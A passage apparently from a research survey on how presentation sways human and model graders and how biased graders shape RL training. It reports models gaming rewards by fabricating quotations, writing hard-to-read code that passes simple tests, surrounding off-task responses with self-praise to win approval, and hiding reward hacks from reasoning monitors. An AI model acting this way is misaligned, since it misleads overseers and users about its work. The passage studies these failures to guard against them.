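The newest models tested are thus still lenient and sensitive to wording. It is less clear whether they still pass invalid reasoning when the final answer is right, because the latest Claude and GPT models that Sun and colleagues tested, Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, are older than the leaders on SAGE. SAGE also contains no proofs written by models, and student work may be easier to grade, since graders miss far more errors in the polished solutions of strong models than in those of weak ones.

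## How human graders respond to presentation

Researchers usually judge a model grader by how well it agrees with people, but people respond to presentation too. Human graders rarely have the time or knowledge to check a whole answer, so they check what is easy to check and infer the rest from tone, structure and apparent effort. In the round-trip example, anyone can quickly confirm that the mean of 30 and 60 is 45, but deciding whether the mean is the right quantity takes more thought. A grader who skips that step will find no error in the long, wrong answer, because its arithmetic is correct.

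Some invented numbers show why time matters. Suppose a solution has ten steps, one of them wrong, and the grader picks a few steps at random and checks them properly. Let $c$ be the chance that these include the wrong step. Let $a$ be the chance that a grader who has found nothing wrong accepts the solution on its general impression. The false positive rate is then

$$(1-c)\,a$$

A grader with time to check three steps has a $c$ of 0.3. If a plain solution makes a good enough impression 60% of the time ($a$ = 0.6), the false positive rate is 42%. If better presentation raises $a$ to 90%, the rate is 63%. For a grader with time to check nine steps ($c$ = 0.9), the two rates are 6% and 9%. Better presentation raises the false positive rate by 21 percentage points for the first grader and 3 for the second.

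Lack of knowledge has the same effect as lack of time, because graders can't check a step they don't understand. Presentation can also lower $c$ itself, for instance by making the faulty step hard to follow.

### Meaningless mathematics in research abstracts

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested how readers respond to a detail that many of them can't evaluate. The participants were 200 American adults, recruited online, who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and one about job seekers with a criminal record, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

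One of the two abstracts, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence. The sentence described a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Nothing in either abstract corresponded to these effects or to the equation's symbols. The table shows how much higher readers rated the abstract with the equation than the one without it.

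| Field of degree | Readers | Average advantage of the added equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The overall effect is small, about a fifth of the standard deviation of these differences, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. Readers with technical degrees showed no sign of it. The medical group is too small to tell whether the effect occurs there.

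Experience of reading research didn't weaken the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Knowing the subject may matter more than being used to reading research, although people with different degrees also differ in other ways, and Eriksson didn't test mathematical skill directly. Eriksson also describes a 2008 study in which Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological phenomena. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the addition, but neuroscientists didn't, and sometimes found them less satisfying.

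The symbols themselves may not have impressed anyone. The added sentence also claims that the researchers developed a model, so a trusting reader would think they had done more work. The experiment couldn't separate these two explanations because it had no version that included the sentence without the equation. Under either explanation, readers gave credit for something they had not checked.

### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

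In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people grade a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The graders could check the answers but had little time. RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Since people can't rate every answer during training, an automatic reward stands in for their ratings.

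In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork to grade the answers. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to judge whether the model's answer was correct, earning $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

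The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, with a reward based either on people's judgments of similar arguments or on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two models. The programming reward checked only whether a program passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All verdicts in error, before → after |
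|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, which the paper's summary gives as percentages. Relative to where they started, both rates rose by about 60%. The model's accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the rise. In the first reading case, the graders did worse than chance.

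A passage averages about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 3,800 words. At 250 words a minute, a grader can read about a fifth of it in three minutes. Graders therefore had to depend on the evidence in the model's argument. Before training, the model often undermined its own argument, for example by defending one option and then choosing the other, or by inventing evidence unrelated to its answer. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, it made up a quotation full of economic figures, and a grader cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The model also selected real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and a grader who checked these against the text would find them there.

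The programming graders show more directly how people limit their checking. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. Their verdicts correlated at 0.59 with whether a program passed the two simplest tests, but only at 0.49 with whether it was correct. Two graders' verdicts correlated at 0.63, so the two simplest tests predicted a grader's verdict almost as well as another grader's verdict did.

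Wen and colleagues found that before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a grader wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all three to five of a grader's tests. The programs had also become harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, yet the graders' own tests caught only the earlier model's program. That program's clear structure also made its mistake easy to find.

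Here, worse presentation misled the graders. The unreadable code made its logic harder to follow, so they depended on simple tests, and the training had rewarded passing those tests. The graders tried at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

### What the re-examination changes

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind these results and found serious problems with the training. For the reading task, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. The model therefore usually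 couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it, so the model could mainly learn to sound right. When they reran the original training, the resulting models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the whole passage available to both the model and the reward, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

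Chandna and colleagues attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but another of their runs doesn't fit that explanation well. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model and the new prompts, accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but they no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell. The choice of model or the prompts must also have mattered. Looking for a rise in reward alongside a fall in accuracy is also a stricter test than the original claim requires, which is only that people accept more wrong answers while accuracy stays flat. Nobody showed the answers from the new runs to human graders, so it is unknown how convincing people would have found them.

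Wen and colleagues answered that they limited the information by design, since people with little time can't consult everything either. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen pointed to earlier experiments in which human judges did not have the full story. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other sources of information, and that Wen's paper never mentions the restriction. The defense is reasonable for the reward, which was meant to imitate a hurried reader, but much weaker for the model that wrote the answers, because a reader's lack of time doesn't justify withholding the passage from that model.

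The programming result has held up better. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. This objection is plausible, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the training, so they have not shown that the result fails to replicate.

None of these problems affects how the graders judged the answers. The graders had the full passage and a reason to be accurate, and they accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers the model gave after training. The experiment remains good evidence that a consistent argument with plausible evidence can lead a reader who has three minutes to accept a wrong answer, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary training leads models to write such arguments.

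### Preferred formats and finding errors

People comparing texts often prefer the more structured or polished one. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific texts with versions reworked by a language model and tended to find the reworked versions clearer and more exciting. They disagreed about which were more trustworthy, with some strongly favoring the human text and others the model's.

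*Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) reports that lay readers consistently preferred explanations written by models, even though these scored lower on expert-developed measures of good health communication. The researchers suggest that the structure and neutral tone made the explanations seem complete. The expert measures covered qualities such as persuasive strategy and appeal to moral values, not accuracy, so the readers may have been right to prefer the models' plainer style.

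Researchers can compare what readers prefer with what is useful to them only if the readers also have errors to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave 50 people, recruited through announcements in university classes, the same problems, with the reasoning presented in six formats. GPT-5 wrote all the reasoning, and the researchers kept only problems it had solved correctly in every format. They then planted a single error in some of the reasoning and asked participants to find the faulty step, if there was one.

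| Format | Preferred overall | Found the planted error | False alarms on correct reasoning | Ease of understanding, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan first, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.62 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.12 |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.28 |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.08 |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.66 |
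| Majority of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.61 |

The plan format got the most votes, but participants found 57.1% of the errors in it, compared with 95.5% in plain step-by-step reasoning. Lim and colleagues conclude that people do not prefer the formats that best help them check an answer.

The overall vote only weakly supports this, because the plan format beat plain steps by just 13 votes to 11. The smaller problems tied with plain steps in the vote, and participants found errors almost as well with them. The mismatch was larger for confidence, with 16 participants saying the plan made them most confident in a decision, 15 choosing the smaller problems, and only four choosing plain steps. Participants did have some awareness of what helped them, since plain steps got the most votes for making errors easy to detect.

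The difference in error detection between the plan and plain steps is so large that it is unlikely to be chance, even with only about 20 faulty examples of each. The false alarm rates are far less certain. The published percentages match two false alarms in 26 for plain steps and five in 24 for the smaller problems, so the nearly threefold gap may come from only three verdicts.

Two features of the design also complicate the comparison. For factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the smaller problems and the template, so these two formats had a different mix of errors from the rest. Each participant also saw the same problem in all six formats, some correct and some faulty, and so could find an error by comparing versions, which readers with a single answer can't do.

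Format doesn't always make a difference. In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), 18 graduate students read the combined reasoning of four models as a graph, a vote or a debate. They answered 79% to 82% of questions about the reasoning correctly, with no significant difference between formats. But the questions tested whether the students had followed the reasoning, which a reader can do without noticing that it is wrong.

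### Whether an explanation exposes an error

Zhu and colleagues propose error verifiability, a measure of how well an explanation lets a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Plain accuracy is unsuitable because a grader can score well by accepting nearly everything when most answers are right, as Qwen3-8B's grading of easy arithmetic showed.

They therefore sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a grader judged it correctly without the explanation. Then they calculate the share of correct verdicts in each group when a grader does see the explanation, and average the four shares:

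$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}}\right)$$

The first two groups contain wrong answers, which the grader without an explanation accepted (FP) or rejected (TN). The other two contain right answers, which that grader rejected (FN) or accepted (TP). A grader who accepts everything scores 0 on both groups of wrong answers and 1 on both groups of right ones, for an average of 0.5, the same as guessing.

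Explanations barely changed the accuracy of the 19 students in this study. The students were undergraduates who had passed a placement test in mathematics and English, and they could usually judge the answers without help. The study therefore can't show how explanations affect people who can't solve the problems themselves, who depend on explanations most.

All the other results come from three small model graders. Zhu and colleagues used them in place of people because the graders' verdicts on explained answers agreed moderately well with the students' (a kappa of 0.50). With these graders, error verifiability did not improve as the answering models got better. Across seven answering models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest verifiability scores, and the gap was concentrated in wrong answers.

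The researchers also followed two models through the stages of their training. The accuracy of one, Tulu3.1-8B, rose by as much as 56 percentage points on grade-school mathematics, while its verifiability changed little. During the stage that trains on preferences between answers, graders' share of correct verdicts on its most deceptive wrong answers fell from 72% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this stage makes wrong explanations more fluent and so removes clues. The mistakes themselves may instead become subtler, as they do in stronger models.

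Rewording the explanations didn't help the graders, and neither did adding statements of confidence that matched the model's real accuracy. Two methods that added new information did help. One rewrote explanations of mathematics answers after comparing them with the model's other attempts at the same problem, which exposes disagreements. The other rewrote explanations of factual answers using an external fact check. If people respond in the same way, a wrong answer is no easier for them to spot when its explanation is clear than when it is clumsy.

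### Experts and the reasons they give

Graders who know a subject well can easily check more of an answer. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the researcher Anson Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 a task from his own job, which was to analyze data and write an article about the results. The draft looked acceptable, but it had so many problems of style and factual accuracy that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. A reader who didn't know the data could have noticed the style problems but probably not the factual errors.

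Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has since extended this approach to a range of its regular tasks, which it grades by the standards it expects of human work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that all six models tested fell short of the standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. These tasks differ from benchmarks in many ways besides who grades them, so the scores are weak evidence of how far appearance misleads people who know less about the work.

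*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) makes a more direct comparison between deep experts, who know the specific topic of an answer, and near-experts, whose knowledge is less specific. When an expert and a model grader disagreed about whether an answer was relevant, the expert saw the model's explanation and could keep their own verdict, switch to the model's, or accept the model's as a matter of opinion. Both groups kept their own verdict in 15% to 17% of cases, but near-experts switched significantly more often, while deep experts usually treated the disagreement as a matter of opinion.

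The model may have been right in some of those cases, so switching isn't always a mistake. But the same study found that the model grader's scores were consistently closer to those of near-experts than to those of specialists, so a developer who tests a model grader against near-experts may overestimate how well it would agree with specialists.

Experts with plenty of time still take appearance into account. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared reports, spreadsheets, slides and other work products made by models and by other professionals in the same occupation. The graders weren't told who or what had made each one, although the style sometimes revealed it. Comparisons took more than an hour on average, and the graders wrote down their reasons.

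Experts judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work to be as good as the human version or better, the highest share among the seven models tested. Claude stood out for aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy and had the fewest problems following instructions. When experts preferred the human version to GPT-5's, the main reason they gave was formatting.

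Much of this was fair, because more than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares, and a slide deck has to be readable to be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues then told GPT-5 to inspect its layout, check its work for correctness and avoid wordiness. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with severe formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Because the instructions also covered correctness, better formatting may account for only part of that gain.

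The recorded reasons don't show whether experts ever chose an attractive document over a more accurate one. The analysis assigned each comparison only one main reason, so a document whose loss was attributed to formatting may or may not also have contained factual errors. Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, so even after an hour's work the verdict depended partly on who was grading, as it did with the olympiad proofs.

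## What happens when the score becomes a training reward

When developers use a biased score as a training reward, a grader's slight preference for headings or reassuring remarks can lead the model to include them in nearly every answer. Using the score only to compare finished models distorts their ranking but doesn't change their answers.

### How a small bias becomes a habit

In each round of training, the model writes several answers to a question, the grader scores them, and a program adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Mahmoud and colleagues used a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the adjustment depends on each answer's advantage:

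$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to the same question.

Suppose the model writes four answers to the round-trip question, and the grader scores each one from 0 to 1. The grader gives much higher scores for the correct result, 40 km/h, and slightly higher scores for good presentation. The table shows two invented groups that differ only in their first answer.

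| Answer | Score, all wrong | Advantage | Score, one correct | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare result (45 km/h in one group, 40 km/h in the other) | 0.30 | −0.82 | 0.90 | +1.73 |
| Bare result, 45 km/h | 0.30 | −0.82 | 0.30 | −0.68 |
| 45 km/h with a heading | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.32 | −0.60 |
| 45 km/h with a heading and a claimed check | 0.36 | +1.63 | 0.36 | −0.44 |

When one answer is correct, training makes it more likely and makes all the wrong answers less likely, however well presented they are. When all four are wrong, they differ only in presentation, so training reinforces the heading and the claimed check. It reinforces the top-scoring wrong answer almost as strongly as the correct one (+1.63 against +1.73), even though the wrong answer led by 0.04 points instead of 0.54, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the lead.

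A program that only matched final answers would give all four wrong answers a zero, and the model would learn nothing from the group. If the grader also responds to presentation, the model learns presentation from the same group. Such groups are common on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 44% of its groups of 16 answers will contain no correct answer. Presentation also decides the ranking when every answer is correct, but in that case the answers being reinforced are at least correct.

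Repeated training can make a rare claim common. Suppose 5% of a model's answers begin with a claim that the work was checked, and each round of training raises the odds of that claim by 2%. The share reaches 28% after 100 rounds, 73% after 200 and 95% after 300, even if the model gets no better at solving problems. The pressure fades once every answer in a group contains the claim, but by then the habit is established. Training can only reinforce what the model sometimes writes, which may be why the claims of compliance that Wang and colleagues found were so common in a model that had first imitated answers containing them.

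Real training affects many features at once, and these can interact. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common.

### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues studied this process in rubric-based training and distinguished two ways it can go wrong. The grader may credit an answer for criteria it doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters, so that even a perfect grader would reward the wrong answers.

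The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded some of the answers with the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched those of the panel's majority 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science. GPT-OSS-120B's matched 92% of the time in both.

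Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the exploitation rate, the share of newly earned credit that the answers don't deserve according to the panel:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The sums run over all criteria for 300 test questions, and $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion now but did not at the previous test, and 0 otherwise. $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel models reject it. If the newly credited criteria are worth 50 points and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 20 of those points, the rate is 40%.

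| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

The rate can rise even if the amount of false credit stays the same, because real improvements can run out. This probably explains part of the rise, since the panel's score for the weak-grader medical run stopped improving after about 250 steps. Still, by the end of both weak-grader runs, most of the improvements the grader rewarded were ones that no panel member could find.

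Training with the weak grader did produce some real gains at first. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 before slipping to 0.36. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics by physicians, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed near that level. The weak grader's own score peaked at or near the end of every run, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen no reason to stop training.

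The exploitation rates for the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, are harder to interpret. On a separate set of answers marked by human experts, it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credit it gave and the panel rejected may have been deserved. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts less well, so the difference between the two graders is better supported than the rates themselves.

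The researchers had GPT-5.4 compare the training grader's explanation with the panel's in 53,447 cases of false credit to find out how the graders went wrong. In 36% of the cases, a criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some. In 35%, the grader inferred something that the answer never stated, or overlooked a missing reason or qualification. The other 29% were loose matches, such as an answer on the right topic that didn't make the required claim. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much false credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two graders made nearly the same mix of errors.

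A panel of leading models is too expensive for many developers to run throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second grader. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how probable those answers would be if the model couldn't see the rubric. As training teaches the model to write such answers unprompted, the two probabilities converge:

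$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\ell_{\text{question only}} - \ell_{\text{question and rubric}}\right]$$

Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative and moves towards zero while the model is still learning to satisfy the rubric. In all four runs, its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak grader, $\Delta$ stalled or reversed midway, which would have been a developer's signal to stop. However, $\Delta$ can't detect a bad rubric, because its standard is a set of answers written to satisfy that rubric.

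### What the rubric leaves out

Better grading made the training more effective, but it didn't ensure better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three panel models compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong grader. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

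| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The reversal is partly due to the instructions. The prompt without the rubric told graders to mark a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer with none, and it defined factual correctness by the number of false claims. Over training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, which leaves room for many more claims. When the trained model met more of the criteria that require content, its answers tended to contain more false claims, but the *share* of claims that were false hardly changed. The model may therefore have scored lower on correctness because it made more claims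 of about the same reliability. The additional false claims are still bad for a patient who acts on one, and the instructions seem to describe fairly what a reader wants.

The strong grader reduced the damage. According to GPT-5.4, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the best of the four runs, the original model's answers won more often than the trained model's.

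Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the balance of the rubrics. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics by what the grader must look for. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for including something, held 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content, such as a requirement that the answer contain no incorrect medical statements, held 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria met by the model being trained rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which take one stock sentence.

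"Presence-based" here includes criteria that require an answer to say something true. The largest category, with 49.4% of the weight, requires specific statements, for example that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. Even "states that the average speed is 40 km/h" would count as presence-based. But these criteria can't lower the score when the answer also says something false.

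A rubric from the same collection, shown in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), illustrates how this can work on a question with a definite answer. The task is to find the probability that a die shows a number that is neither odd nor a multiple of 5. The numbers that qualify are 2, 4 and 6, so the answer is 1/2. One of the rubric's 16 criteria is giving that answer, but others include listing all six outcomes, using consistent terminology, having at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings, and writing a formula in a particular typesetting format.

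A short answer that names the three numbers and gives 3/6 = 1/2 would meet about six of the criteria. A long answer might count the 5 twice, once as odd and once as a multiple of 5, and arrive at 1/3. It could still meet about ten if it listed the outcomes, identified the odd numbers and the multiple of 5, and followed the required layout. The criteria are weighted, which could change the result, but before weighting the correct answer could be about four criteria behind the wrong one.

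The evidence that this imbalance caused the decline is correlational. Answers that met more presence-based criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53 across stages of training, after adjusting for differences between questions), while meeting the other criteria was unrelated to length. But nobody trained a model on the same questions with different weights, and each setting had only one training run. HealthBench allows a partial comparison, since its rubrics put 76.1% of their weight on presence-based criteria and 22.5% on the others. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points on its questions. This smaller drop is consistent with the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the questions and the model's answers also differ.

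HealthBench therefore has a weakness as a test of the first problem. A rising HealthBench score is evidence that the model satisfies a second set of rubrics, which also mostly check whether certain content is present in an answer. Graders without a rubric still slightly preferred the original model's answers to the same questions.

### Graders that reason before scoring

If stronger graders are harder to exploit, graders that reason before giving a score might be too. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests whose answers no program can check. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard and trained small Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these graders gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. They then used each grader's scores as the reward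 for training a model for up to 1,200 steps, and GPT-OSS-120B scored the results.

| Grader used for the reward | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B (perfect = 100) | GPT-OSS-120B's scores as training continued |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 85.1 | Never became high |
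| 4B, reasoning copied from GPT-OSS-120B | 85.9 | Became very high |
| 8B, reasoning copied from GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3 | Became very high |

The trained models eventually earned nearly the highest possible reward from every grader. With graders that didn't reason, the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave the models' answers fell sharply while the graders' reward was still high. Larger graders only delayed the fall. Neither rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B nor a penalty for drifting from the original model prevented it.

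A grader's agreement on a fixed set of answers barely predicted the results of training against it. The 14B grader with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table and still failed, while training against a 4B grader with lower agreement produced models that GPT-OSS-120B rated very highly. A fixed test measures how a grader handles ordinary answers, but during training the model keeps producing new kinds of answers and repeats the ones the grader overrates.

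The high scores were also misleading. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained with the 4B reasoning grader. In every one, the model avoided the task and surrounded its response with text that persuaded graders to approve it, including praise for the response. The scores from GPT-OSS-120B had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, presumably when the Llama model discovered this strategy.

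The strategy also worked on a grader that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing questions of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, the small Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5's 85.2%, but it scored only 39.1% on the hard technical questions. Another version, trained with a grader that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical questions, both within two points of o3, a far stronger model. The other two models in the study didn't reach such scores, so the result depends partly on which model is trained.

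In any study that checks a training grader against a stronger one, a fall in the stronger grader's score is good evidence that training has gone wrong, but a rise is weaker evidence of improvement, because both graders may have the same blind spot. A shared blind spot is especially likely here because the small graders had copied the larger one's reasoning. Mahmoud and colleagues also used GPT-OSS-120B as the strong grader, and their runs ended after fewer than 500 steps. Longer training might have produced a similar result, though the comparison is rough because steps differ in size between the two studies. Their panel of three models from different companies offers more protection against shared blind spots, and it detected a decline in quality once it stopped using the rubrics.

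Liu and colleagues repeatedly rewrote the instructions for the grader, GPT-OSS-120B, to target the strategy, but it still gave the responses high marks. Putting pressure on the trained model's written reasoning can make reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task better) harder to detect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that applied such pressure and was not part of any production model. Signs of reward hacking became 26% more frequent in the model's solutions, while terms associated with it became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline.

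### Changing the rubric at every step

A rubric is easier to exploit if it never changes. Once a model finds an easy way to meet a criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy list, it earns the same reward at each training step. Shan and Shao (2026) call this overfitting in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, meaning that the model learns the peculiarities of one set of criteria instead of the quality they are meant to measure.

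Yang and colleagues used a standard technique for reducing overfitting. At every training step, their method ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria for each question, always keeping at least three, and calculates the score from the rest. It uses the same criteria for all answers to a question so that their scores are comparable. The grader already assesses the whole rubric at once, so the method requires no extra grading.

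Dropping criteria at random hardly changes which answers the score favors on average. It changes how reliably it favors them. Suppose an answer leads the others by four points because of a single criterion worth four, and another leads by four points because of four criteria worth one each. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both leads average two points. But the lead based on one criterion disappears completely in half of the steps, and the lead based on four disappears in only one step out of 16. In general, if $\delta_k$ is how far an answer's result on criterion $k$ differs from the group's average, and $f$ is the chance of dropping a criterion, the variance of the answer's lead over the average is

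$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

The squared weights make the reward noisiest for answers that depend on one heavily weighted criterion, so a trick that satisfies only that criterion should spread more slowly. The researchers offer this as motivation for the method and don't claim to have proven that it explains why the method works.

They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, graded the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table shows the percentage scores Sonnet gave the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

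| Criteria dropped | Medicine, highest score | Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | Science, highest score | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Without dropout, the scores rose and then fell, as they had with Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader. In medicine, Claude's score peaked around step 240, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and in science every answer reached the length limit. With half the criteria dropped, the average score late in training was 2.0 points higher in medicine and 7.0 points higher in science. On the science questions, scores improved more on criteria that asked for comparisons or limitations than on those that asked for examples, so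 the extra credit seems to reflect more substance.

The medical gain is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers ran nearly every setting only once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout twice. It averaged 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The science gains for the 8-billion-parameter model are more credible because they are larger than the difference between those two runs and appear at both dropout rates. Dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score slightly, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer.

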